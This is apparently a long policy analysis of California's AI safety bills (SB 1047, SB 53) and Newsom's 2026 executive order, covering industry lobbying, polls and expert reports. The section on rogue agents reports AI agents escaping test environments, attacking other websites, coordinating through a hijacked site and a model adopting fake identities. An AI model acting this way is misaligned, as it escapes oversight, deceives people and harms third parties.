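| Treated fine-tuners as developers only if they spent more than $10 million | Anthropic, open-source developers | The original developer's duties over other people's changes |

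Some critics thought the concessions changed little. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI*, an article hostile to the bill, said the amendments had removed the Frontier Model Division "in name only". That is partly right, because the Board of Frontier Models survived, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed in June to oversee the division. The Government Operations Agency also gained the power to set binding rules for auditors. But the agency's guidance on safety protocols would not have bound developers, as Anthropic read the amended text, so companies would have had more freedom over what their plans contained.

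The new fine-tuning rule also gave Anthropic only part of what it had wanted. Anthropic had proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. If a model cost $500 million to train, a fine-tuner would have counted as a developer after spending $50 million under Anthropic's version, but $10 million under Wiener's.

Wiener refused several other requests. He kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days, and the whistleblower protections for contractors, which it wanted to remove. He also kept the requirement that operators of computing clusters check their customers, and the catch-all category of critical harm. The audit provision became stricter over the summer. Audits were compulsory from 2028 in the June committee proposal and from 2026 in the final text.

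### Anthropic's answer

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about "halfway" between the original and the company's own version. He now believed its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although he was not certain.

Amodei saw three main benefits in the bill. It would require companies to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, at a time when nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. It would reward effective plans by tying liability to their quality. It would also push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk. He thought companies like his could manage the cost.

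His remaining worries were mostly about enforcement before any harm had occurred. The Attorney General could still seek injunctions to enforce the whole bill. Auditors would have to check whether a company had taken "reasonable care", and because that phrase is vague, they might stray from the main safety questions. He thought the state could avoid these problems by applying the law with restraint.

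Anthropic provides the clearest test because it put its terms in writing before it knew which ones lawmakers would accept. Lawmakers accepted roughly half of them, and Anthropic moved from refusing support to cautious approval, though it stopped short of asking Newsom to sign. Its view of the danger had not softened. In July it expected models capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and in August Amodei wrote that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. The change in the bill is therefore the obvious explanation for the change in Anthropic's position.

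The test has a weakness, because Anthropic presents itself as unusually careful about safety and would have looked bad opposing a bill rewritten largely at its request. But it faced that pressure only because it had publicly made a specific offer, which most opponents avoided doing.

Amodei also attributed experts' disagreement about the bill to the pace of AI progress. Rapid progress makes regulation urgent, he argued, but it also means that methods for reducing the risk are still changing, so a detailed rule may soon be wrong. People who agree on how fast AI is advancing can therefore draw opposite conclusions about what to do. He favored a flexible law that might become more prescriptive once good practice had settled, perhaps in two or three years.

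### The opponents who stayed put

In July Anthropic had predicted that reducing the bill to its "safety core" could broaden support for it. Support hardly broadened among the organised opponents. OpenAI sent its letter against the bill on the same day as Amodei's. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta had written to Wiener with concerns, and that Meta thought the bill would make California unfavourable for developing AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto on 22 August, arguing that the bill would duplicate federal efforts. According to Fortune (2024), San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed it.

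Continued opposition is evidence of a hidden motive only if the amendments had met the opponent's stated objection, and often they had not. Lofgren and Eshoo credited Wiener with "great improvements", including the new public reporting rules, and would have supported the whistleblower protections and the CalCompute research cluster. But they still thought that the bill was not backed by evidence, would discourage open models and dealt with a federal subject. The amendments had not changed any of that, so one would expect them to stay opposed if they meant what they wrote.

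In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, dismissed the amendments as "more about optics than substance" because they pleased a few leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers. The higher fine-tuning threshold helped some open-source developers, but it did not remove the fear that Meta would stop publishing its best models.

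Meta's position is harder to assess because the company had not set terms that Wiener could try to meet. About a week before the amendments, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said that Meta shared Wiener's goals but that the bill was "really hard" to "red line and fix". That may have been an honest judgment of a bill whose whole approach Meta disliked.

By June, Wiener had already added the $100 million floor, which put nearly all startups outside the bill's direct reach. In an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, Midha, a partner at the firm, allowed that the floor might seem like a reasonable compromise but objected that the bill still regulated models instead of malicious uses. That objection is coherent, and the floor did not address it. But if the direct burden on startups had been the firm's main concern, the floor should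 have softened its opposition. In August, Andreessen Horowitz was still telling Wiener that his bill would hinder innovation and investment.

Opposition to SB 1047 grew in the state Senate even though the bill had been softened. Senators passed the stricter version by 32 to 1 in May and the softer one by 30 to 9 in August. Those who turned against it were probably responding to the summer campaign against the bill, since Wiener had mostly removed provisions that its critics disliked.

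### What the pollsters asked

Both sides also claimed public support. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI oversight, ran three polls in California during the summer. AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports 59% support in July, its *Poll* reports 65% in early August, and its third poll found 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce found only 28% in favour.

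The bill's sponsors reported the highest support figures. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) covers the group's own national voter poll and an earlier California poll by David Binder Research. The table shows the main phrases of each question beside its result.

| Poll | How the question described the bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AIPI, California, July to late August 2024 | Companies must "conduct safety tests" and are liable for catastrophic harm if they did not take "appropriate precautions" | Support of 59%, 65% and 70% |
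| Chamber of Commerce, California, August 2024 | "a new California state regulatory agency"; startups might "pay tens of millions of dollars in fines" to "state bureaucrats" who give orders | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral |
| David Binder Research, California, 2024 | Companies must "test for safety risks" and "add reasonable safeguards" if a model could cause catastrophic harm | 77% support |
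| YouGov, United States, September 2024 | Almost the same words as the Binder question | 78% support; 80% wanted Newsom to sign |

The Chamber's question was in effect about the design, and it did not mention any danger from AI. The sponsors' questions were in effect about the risk. They mentioned power cuts, financial disruption and biological weapons, but no costs or objections.

The Chamber's wording was also misleading. The bill at that point did create a state regulator, but fines on that scale could fall only on companies that spent very large sums on a model, and few people would call those companies small startups. Lovely (2024), in *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill*, accused the industry of running a push poll, which spreads a message under the guise of measuring opinion.

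AIPI's July question was fairer because it included the opponents' case that supporters were "fear mongering", that the bill would create red tape and drive companies away, and that small and open-source developers would suffer most (AIPI 2024, detailed July results). Its basic description of the bill was still attractive, since few people oppose safety tests. The best check on AIPI's wording came in September, when it wrote a question with an economist who opposed the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than 60% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill.

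Random sampling error cannot explain the gap between the AIPI and Chamber polls. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt 2024) describes what was probably the Chamber's survey, which reached 1,005 likely voters on 9–12 August. Opponents of the bill led by 18 points in the Chamber's poll, while AIPI found at about the same time that supporters led by 40 points, 65% to 25%. Random error in samples of about a thousand people is only a few points, so most of the difference must come from the questions, although how the firms found and weighted their respondents may have added to it.

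The rise in support in AIPI's own figures is less certain. AIPI (2024) gives a margin of error of 5.2 points for July, so the increase to 65% in early August could be chance. The 11-point rise by late August probably wasn't chance, if the polls were otherwise alike. Opposition also grew at first, from 20% to 25%, while the share who were unsure fell from 22% to 10%, so some of the early rise in support may reflect people making up their minds.

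None of these polls can show whether the August amendments won anyone over. AIPI's question mentioned only safety tests and liability, which were in the bill before and after the amendments, so respondents were not comparing two designs. AIPI's second poll did ask about the changes Anthropic wanted, and AIPI reported that voters preferred the stronger bill. If that is right, Wiener was moving away from public opinion to satisfy companies. Rosenblatt's survey had a result more helpful to opponents, with 51% preferring federal rules on AI and 25% preferring state ones. A person could hold that view and still want California to act while Congress did nothing.

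### The report that followed the veto

After vetoing the bill, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose "workable guardrails", according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had attacked SB 1047 in *Fortune*; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

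The report's approach was "trust but verify". It argued that developers know more than anyone about the risks of their models, so the state should make them disclose what they know. It cited tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. But developers can disclose only what they have found out, so the report argued that outsiders should examine the models as well. It also recommended requiring developers to report serious incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It suggested that whistleblower protection might extend to dangerous conduct that breaks no law.

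The authors thought training compute worked best as an easy-to-apply first filter for deciding which companies to cover. They warned against choosing companies by size, because a small firm, such as China's DeepSeek, can build a powerful model. They also wanted lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI models add beyond that of earlier tools such as search engines.

The evidence had changed since the veto, and some of it came from the developers. In July 2025 an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) repeated two of the report's examples. OpenAI had written in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Google had found that one of its Gemini models had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks. In 2024 Lofgren had complained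 that there was little evidence of such dangers. A developer's warning is harder to dismiss than an advocacy group's forecast, though it doesn't prove that someone could carry out an attack.

Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a September 2025 news article, described it as ironic that the group's recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed. It also noted that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability, which was a large omission. Liability for other people's misuse had been central to Li's criticism in 2024, so she could lead this work without changing her mind about SB 1047, although she was now recommending that the state demand information about risks before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic later hired Cuéllar as its chief global affairs officer, which may make the report look less independent to sceptics, though it does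 not show that he favoured the company in 2025.

### SB 53 beside SB 1047

Wiener based SB 53 on the working group's report. The table compares the final texts of his two bills, drawing on the analysis of SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote for a September hearing.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing for a new model | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million |
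| Harms | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion, in one incident |
| Care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No legal standard of care; the company publishes its own plan and must follow it |
| Liability | The Attorney General could seek uncapped damages | No new liability for a catastrophe |
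| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |

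SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047 in most respects, and it was weakened further as it moved through the legislature. The July version would have required audits from 2030 and made companies disclose whether they could shut down their models. By September lawmakers had removed both provisions, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections. One change made the bill stricter, lowering the number of casualties that counted as a catastrophe from more than 100 to more than 50.

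The definition of a reportable incident narrowed as well. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the theft increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The July draft of SB 53 also counted such a theft as an incident. The final law counts it only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the state may learn of it too late to help.

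SB 53 was stronger in two ways, though. Unlike SB 1047, it allows a penalty for failing to publish a safety plan even if nothing has gone wrong, although the penalty is capped at $1 million, at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. It also has no minimum training cost, so models cannot fall outside the law as computing gets cheaper, which could have happened under SB 1047.

SB 53 resembled Anthropic's July 2024 proposal more than SB 1047 ever had. Companies wrote their own safety plans and had 15 days to report incidents, and the state could penalise them for breaking those plans or misleading the public. The law added no protections for contractors or duties for cluster operators. But it left out the central part of Anthropic's proposal, liability for a catastrophe that better planning would have prevented. Amodei had warned in August 2024 that if the law required only transparency,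 companies could publish very weak plans and risk little more than public disapproval. xAI's cursory safety framework is close to what he described.

SB 53 may still affect liability indirectly. Transformer points out that a victim's lawyers could use published plans to show a court what the industry regards as reasonable care. A company whose plan was much weaker than its rivals' might then have trouble defending itself.

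### Who accepted the narrower law?

Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53 in September 2025, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that Anthropic had also given technical help with the bill, and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a technology trade group. In its letter of support, Anthropic contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. That description was harsher than Amodei's verdict on the amended SB 1047.

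| Actor | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mildly favourable | Supported |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Sought a way to comply through other rules; later welcomed the law |
| Google | Opposed | Not on the Assembly committee's lists |
| Meta | Opposed | Not on the lists; set up a political fund |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Not on the lists; backed a political fund |
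| California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |

OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lawmakers granted part of this by letting the state accept compliance with a federal standard instead, but only if that standard is at least as strict as SB 53. OpenAI later welcomed the law, which fits its long-standing wish for a single national approach. But Transformer quotes Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, as suspecting that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

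Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz did not register a position under their own names, so the lists don't show what they thought of the final text. Meta did launch a political fund in California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another, called Leading the Future. A journalist at Transformer judges that both funds aim to discourage AI regulation "at all costs". The funds make it hard to take Meta's and Andreessen Horowitz's silence as acceptance of the bill.

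The trade groups' objections changed with the bill. In 2024 their side had warned about liability and jail. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet complained about trade secrets, fines for paperwork errors and special whistleblower rules for one industry, and asked for 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, concluded that some opponents were "never going to be happy". But a new bill usually brings new complaints, and the groups could not keep objecting to a liability rule that had been removed. If their objections to the design were sincere, their opposition should have softened when the design changed, and it did slightly, from opposition to conditional opposition. According to Transformer, the industry was also quieter this time, making its case mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspapers.

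The three groups also made an objection that was odd for business lobbyists, that by covering only companies with large revenues, SB 53 ignored "the very real risks" of dangerous models from small ones. They said they had taken the same view of SB 1047, and the working group's report supported them. Taken at face value, this is an argument for more regulation, since the simplest remedy would be to remove the revenue threshold. The groups did not ask for the law to cover fewer large companies in return, so it is hard to tell whether they wanted a wider law or wanted to give legislators a reason to vote against this one.

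SB 53 drew much less opposition than SB 1047 in the Assembly, but about the same in the Senate. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 to 7, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, compared with 30 to 9 the year before. The Senate had earlier passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute. An election between the two bills replaced some members, so the totals do not show how many legislators changed their minds. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

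### Why was SB 53 easier to accept?

The simplest explanation is that the 2024 objections were sincere and Wiener met them in SB 53. Dean Ball's response fits this explanation. He had opposed SB 1047 largely because he thought its liability rules would make advanced open models very hard to publish. SB 53 had no such rules, and although he doubted that it would ease most people's worries about AI, he told Transformer that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing". He had no AI company to protect from costs. He had recently worked in the White House of a president hostile to state regulation, which makes his guarded approval more telling.

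Compliance costs explain the companies' change of position about as well. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* gives this reading in its headline. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other developers already did. A company that already publishes a safety plan spends very little to comply with a law that requires one, and gains if the law binds less careful rivals. It can support such a law whether it thinks a catastrophe is likely or absurd. Support for SB 53 is therefore much weaker evidence of a company's view of the danger than support for SB 1047 would have been.

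Wiener removed the most disputed provisions and most of the cost at the same time, so the effects of the two changes are difficult to separate. The August 2024 amendments are more useful evidence, because they addressed several complaints but left developers paying for audits, tests and shutdown systems. Of the large developers that had raised concerns, only Anthropic is known to have changed its position. OpenAI and Lofgren may have kept theirs because they objected mainly to regulation by a state, which no amendment could have resolved. Cost seems to explain Meta's and Andreessen Horowitz's continued opposition better than any of the provisions Wiener removed, although a general objection to regulating models would also explain it.

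New York could have provided another comparison. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which also relied on safety plans and incident reports. The version it passed was stricter than SB 53, with 72 hours to report an incident and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A company that disliked prescriptive rules but did not mind the expense of transparency rules should have found the two bills similarly acceptable. By 2026, however, New York's transparency rules were substantially the same as California's, so companies never had to comply with the stricter version.

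The politics had also changed between the two bills. The U.S. Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, and Wiener had based SB 53 on a report that Newsom commissioned. In early September 2025, Ball estimated about a 75% chance that SB 53 would become law by the end of the month. A company that expects a law to pass has good reason to welcome the mildest version available. The warnings from OpenAI and Google about their own models may also have changed some minds, but none of the main opponents gave them as the reason for changing position.

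Anthropic's later conduct is the strongest evidence against a purely financial explanation of its position. In July 2024 it wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold for covered models, so that the law would apply to fewer of them. In June 2026 it proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations, which would cover more of its own models. It also sponsored a poll about a Massachusetts bill that would require outside audits, and GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026) reports 75% in favour. The poll's wording is open to the same doubts as that of the 2024 polls. But the timing of Anthropic's shift matches what Amodei told Newsom in August 2024, that more prescriptive rules might make sense within two or three years.

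## Why did the governor veto the bill, and why did he return to its ideas in 2026?

Newsom changed his position more sharply than Anthropic did. He vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed the much narrower SB 53 a year later. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to work out how California could require kill switches and outside safety checks, both of which SB 1047 would have imposed. We can compare these later actions with the reasons he gave in writing for the veto.

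### What Newsom objected to and what he conceded

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who had supported the bill, reprinted the full veto message on his blog, thezvi, and replied to nearly every paragraph.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by the cost and quantity of computing used to train them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill might make the public feel safer than it was. This is an objection to the bill's design, and someone who believed an AI catastrophe was imminent could also make it.

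Newsom also complained that the bill took no account of where a company used its system. Two reporters whom Mowshowitz quotes pointed out, for example, that small models sometimes handle medical records or help run electrical grids, while a large one may only answer customers' questions. Newsom wrote that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This was slightly inaccurate, because the duties fell on the company that trained the model, and a shop that used a covered model to answer its email would have had no duties. Mowshowitz replied that people can quickly put a sufficiently capable model to any function, so rules about functions will not stop the people one most wants to stop.

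The objection about use is partly a view about risk as well as design. If a hospital lets a bad model handle patients' records, the state can find the hospital and fine it. A rule on proper use does little against someone building a weapon in secret. The objection is therefore easier to make for a person who expects ordinary harms to be the bigger problem.

Newsom gave the cost to innovation only half a sentence, warning that the bill might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement".

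Newsom's objection that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems is the hardest to classify. He did not define the phrase, which presumably means measuring how AI's abilities and dangers have changed and projecting the trend forward. A legislature could use such a study to set a better threshold, which is a matter of design, or to decide whether the danger was real enough to need a law. Newsom's other wording suggests that he had the second use at least partly in mind, because it implies a contrast with threats that people had only forecast. He wrote that the AI bills he had signed dealt with "specific, known risks", that federal guidance would guard against "demonstrable risks", and that the state had to protect people from "actual threats".

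The governor also said that any rules had to keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 was more adaptable than he implied, because its thresholds for computing operations could change every year.

Despite these objections, Newsom conceded a great deal. He agreed that there was a problem and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also disagreed with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. If he meant what he wrote, he did not think that AI catastrophe was science fiction or that only Washington should deal with it. His statements do not show how likely he thought a catastrophe was, because a person could say the state should not wait for one whether they put the chance at 0.1% or 5% a year.

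Newsom did not mention liability, open weights or startups in his veto message, though they had dominated the industry's campaign against the bill. Twelve days earlier, on 17 September 2024, he had said at a conference held by the software company Salesforce that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. He also distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said he could not solve for everything. He gave more weight to doubts about the risk in those remarks than in the veto message.

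### Too narrow or too strict?

Wiener complained on the day of the veto that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Wiener also called it absurd to suggest that a bill shaped by leading AI researchers had no basis in evidence. The bill's sponsors mostly attacked the veto itself rather than Newsom's reasons for it, calling it a gamble with public safety or a victory for a rich industry.

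Mowshowitz made Wiener's first point more forcefully. He wrote that Newsom had worried about small developers, then vetoed the bill because it exempted them. He did not believe that a lower threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign. He quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who asked whether anyone in California believed that the exemption was the real reason for the veto. Another critic, Michael Cohen, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill was too narrow, or signed it and extended it later.

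The two complaints can be consistent if the bill targets the wrong models. Suppose ten large models exceed the threshold and a hundred small ones do not, and one model in each group is dangerous. If the duties cost $10 million per model, developers spend $90 million on nine harmless models, and the bill doesn't cover the dangerous small one. A critic can fairly object to both the wasted money and the missed model.

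The objection that the bill left out smaller models is harder to reconcile with the concern about a chilling effect on small developers. The bill could have hurt these developers indirectly, for instance if Meta had stopped publishing the models they build on. But covering more small models would also have burdened them directly, and Newsom did not say how he would have handled that trade-off.

SB 53, the bill Newsom signed next, is a better guide to his reasons. It kept the same compute threshold and also ignores where a model is used. So neither his objection to regulating by size nor his objection to ignoring use was enough by itself to make him reject a bill. His defenders could answer that crude targeting matters less when the duties cost less. In the example above, if the duties cost $200,000 per model, the waste falls from $90 million to $1.8 million. That is reasonable, but it turns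 his main objection into one about cost.

Newsom did follow through on his request for evidence-based analysis. When Li and her colleagues published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), he thanked the experts for responding to his call (Governor of California, 2025). The report drew on modelling and simulations as well as empirical research and history, a broader idea of evidence than "demonstrable risks" suggests. It also accepted training compute as a first filter, and so partly endorsed the trigger Newsom had rejected.

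### Lobbying and ambition

Mowshowitz offered three other explanations for the veto: Newsom feared for the industry, the industry lobbied him successfully, or he did what he thought would help him become president. Piper described Newsom as "in the pocket of lobbyists".

Both sides lobbied heavily. Their letters show what they wanted, but not whether Newsom gave in to pressure or was persuaded by the arguments. Mowshowitz also took Li's appointment as a sign that Andreessen Horowitz had influenced Newsom, since she had fought the bill and had recently launched a startup. But the report she co-led later recommended much of what Newsom had vetoed, so her appointment is poor evidence of industry capture.

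The evidence that political ambition drove the veto is even weaker. Observers widely expect Newsom to run for president in 2028, but that does not show which decision on the bill in 2024 would have helped him. In most polls, Californians favoured the bill, while many technology executives and investors opposed it. Ambition could explain a veto as a way to please donors or a signature as a way to please voters, so the veto does not test that explanation.

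The critics were probably too cynical about Newsom's stated wish to regulate AI more in future, which he later acted on. Mowshowitz found only one person, Dean Ball, willing to defend any of the veto message as sincere, and Ball defended only that wish. Ball and Mowshowitz had taken opposite sides on SB 1047, but both feared that Newsom would now regulate AI use by use. Ball's example was an existing rule, stemming from one of Newsom's executive orders, that made would-be state contractors document every use of generative AI. With SB 53, Newsom instead returned to regulating developers.

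### From rogue agents to an executive order

The events that led the governor back to the vetoed bill's ideas began with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments in 2026, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' websites. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and in May they had taken over a German website and used it as a message board for one another. According to Reuters, OpenAI officials knew for weeks before the public did. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes these cases along with a British government finding that an Anthropic model had adopted several fake identities, and notes that the U.S. Senate was in recess until mid-September.

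Then a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Former colleagues publicly agreed with him, and Amodei called for a slowdown, which other industry leaders endorsed. President Trump called the talk of slowing down a "conspiracy".

Newsom signed two bills on AI assessment around this time. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. The laws help produce auditors the public might trust, but developers would still need a reason to hire them.

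Newsom's executive order of 18 September told agencies to speed up work on both laws. It also told them to recommend, by 16 November, how the state could require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires those companies to publish. The agencies also had to work out how to require a kill switch and make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53's reporting rule had not covered. Kuang called the order a "change of tune" because some of these measures had been in the bill Newsom vetoed.

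### The November report beside SB 1047

The Government Operations Agency published its 85-page answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it: Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Rob Reich of Stanford; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

The table draws on the recommendations listed in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) and on the Governor of California's announcement.

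| | SB 1047 (2024) | Agency's recommendations (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut its model down, and decides when | The developer must demonstrate that it can; the state can order it in an emergency |
| Outside audits | Yearly, by an auditor the developer hires | Testing during training, development and use, by auditors the state licenses and perhaps assigns |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours, for a wider range of incidents than under SB 53 |
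| Who sets the standard | The developer writes its own plan; courts judge whether it took reasonable care | The state sets baseline standards for all AI companies |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Existing protections extended to contractors and former employees |
| AI that builds AI | No specific rule | Disclosure of the computing used, and a power to cap the practice |

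On every row except the one for whistleblowers, the agency went further than Wiener had.

Under the agency's plan, officials could order a shutdown directly when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. That would be faster than suing the company, which matters if agents are copying themselves from one computer to the next. But a wrongful order could be expensive. If a model earns its developer $30 billion a year, a three-day shutdown would cost about $250 million in revenue, not counting losses to the hospitals and businesses that rely on it. Like SB 1047's full shutdown, an order would not reach copies outside the developer's control.

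The row on standard-setting is the most relevant to the old argument over whether officials know enough to prescribe precautions. The agency wants the state to set the minimum standard, but with reference to national and international standards.

SB 1047 would also have let companies choose their own auditors, a weakness that the agency's proposals respond to. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The agency suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies, but it left the legislature to decide who picks and pays them. It also proposed funding the CalCompute cluster with a surcharge on auditors' fees.

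The proposal on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input, had no counterpart in SB 1047. It would let the state cap automated AI research if that research created a material risk of catastrophe. The agency did not want an immediate cap, which annoyed the campaign AI Special Session. The campaign argues that by the time the danger is clear, it may be too late to impose one. Newsom accepted this argument in 2024 when he wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe.

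The recommendations that Newsom's office announced do not include liability for a catastrophe, which was at the centre of the 2024 dispute. A company that met the state's minimum standards might cite its compliance as a defence in an ordinary negligence suit.

### How the companies answered

Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 15 October, while the agencies were still working. According to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company proposed that independent evaluators report serious risks to the Attorney General, who could then ask a court to pause a model if a catastrophe looked likely in the near term. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. Companies would pay into a state fund instead of paying their auditors directly.

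Anthropic's main objection to SB 1047 in 2024 was that it let the state act before any harm occurred. Anthropic had accepted an exception for imminent catastrophes, so its earlier and later positions don't quite contradict each other, but it now wanted much more extensive ways to find such cases and act on them. It also warned that a law focused only on shutdowns could give false comfort, which is close to what Newsom had said about SB 1047. It preferred to include narrower steps, such as switching off a single agent or cutting off one customer.

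OpenAI followed with its recommendations on 20 October. It supported shutdown controls and auditors working inside companies, but not court orders to block risky models. Two years earlier it had told Wiener that such dangers were a federal matter. Now it was advising a state on how to require two of the measures he had proposed, so its objection to state rules evidently did not apply to all of them.

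The reactions to the finished report that Newsom's office chose to publish in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026) were warm. Charlie Bullock had expected the kill switch proposal to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by it. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits and so has a stake in them, welcomed a proposal to apply the strictest rules to companies that spend heavily on research, whatever their revenue. That would close a gap in SB 53's revenue test.

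### A special session that had not happened

Newsom had suggested a special session of the legislature before his order, because laws passed in one could take effect immediately. By late November he had less than six weeks left in office. "I would love to do it," he told the Sacramento Press Club on 23 November, but he said he needed a partner, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). A governor can call a special session but cannot make lawmakers pass anything, and legislative leaders had not committed to the idea.

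On 1 December Newsom announced a substitute, an executive order to be issued the following week that would let agencies prepare for AI laws he hoped would pass in the next few months. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November recommendations, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra would probably decide whether to call a special session. Nobody had called one as of 5 December. Becerra had promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority" and to build on what he called a starting point. Asked whether he was trying to influence his successor, Newsom bristled and said he was doing his own job.

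Newsom therefore seems likely to leave office without having to sign or veto a bill that contains these powers. That limits what his return to them can show, because recommending a law that a successor would have to defend is much less risky for a politician than signing one. Piper's claim that he would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill in 2024 remains untested.

### Evidence, design or politics

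If better design explains his return, the 2026 proposals should address his 2024 objections. They address some. The baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, which deals with the complaint about small models, and two expert reports now support the policy. Newsom's veto message did not object to shutdown systems, audits or incident reports as such, so he could revive them without contradicting himself. But he had also complained about stringency and harm to innovation, and the new proposals are stricter and would probably cost more. The announced recommendations also don't depend on where a company uses its model. Something besides design must have made him willing to accept stricter and probably more expensive rules.

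The evidence had changed. Ziosi and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks have become serious, documented concerns, and they cite models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into databases. Newsom had wanted "demonstrable" risks, and he may have been waiting for this sort of evidence. That fits his decision in 2025. OpenAI and Google published warnings that spring about what their own models could soon do, but in the autumn he still signed a law without audits or a shutdown duty. He returned to the bill's ideas after incidents like those the paper cites had occurred.

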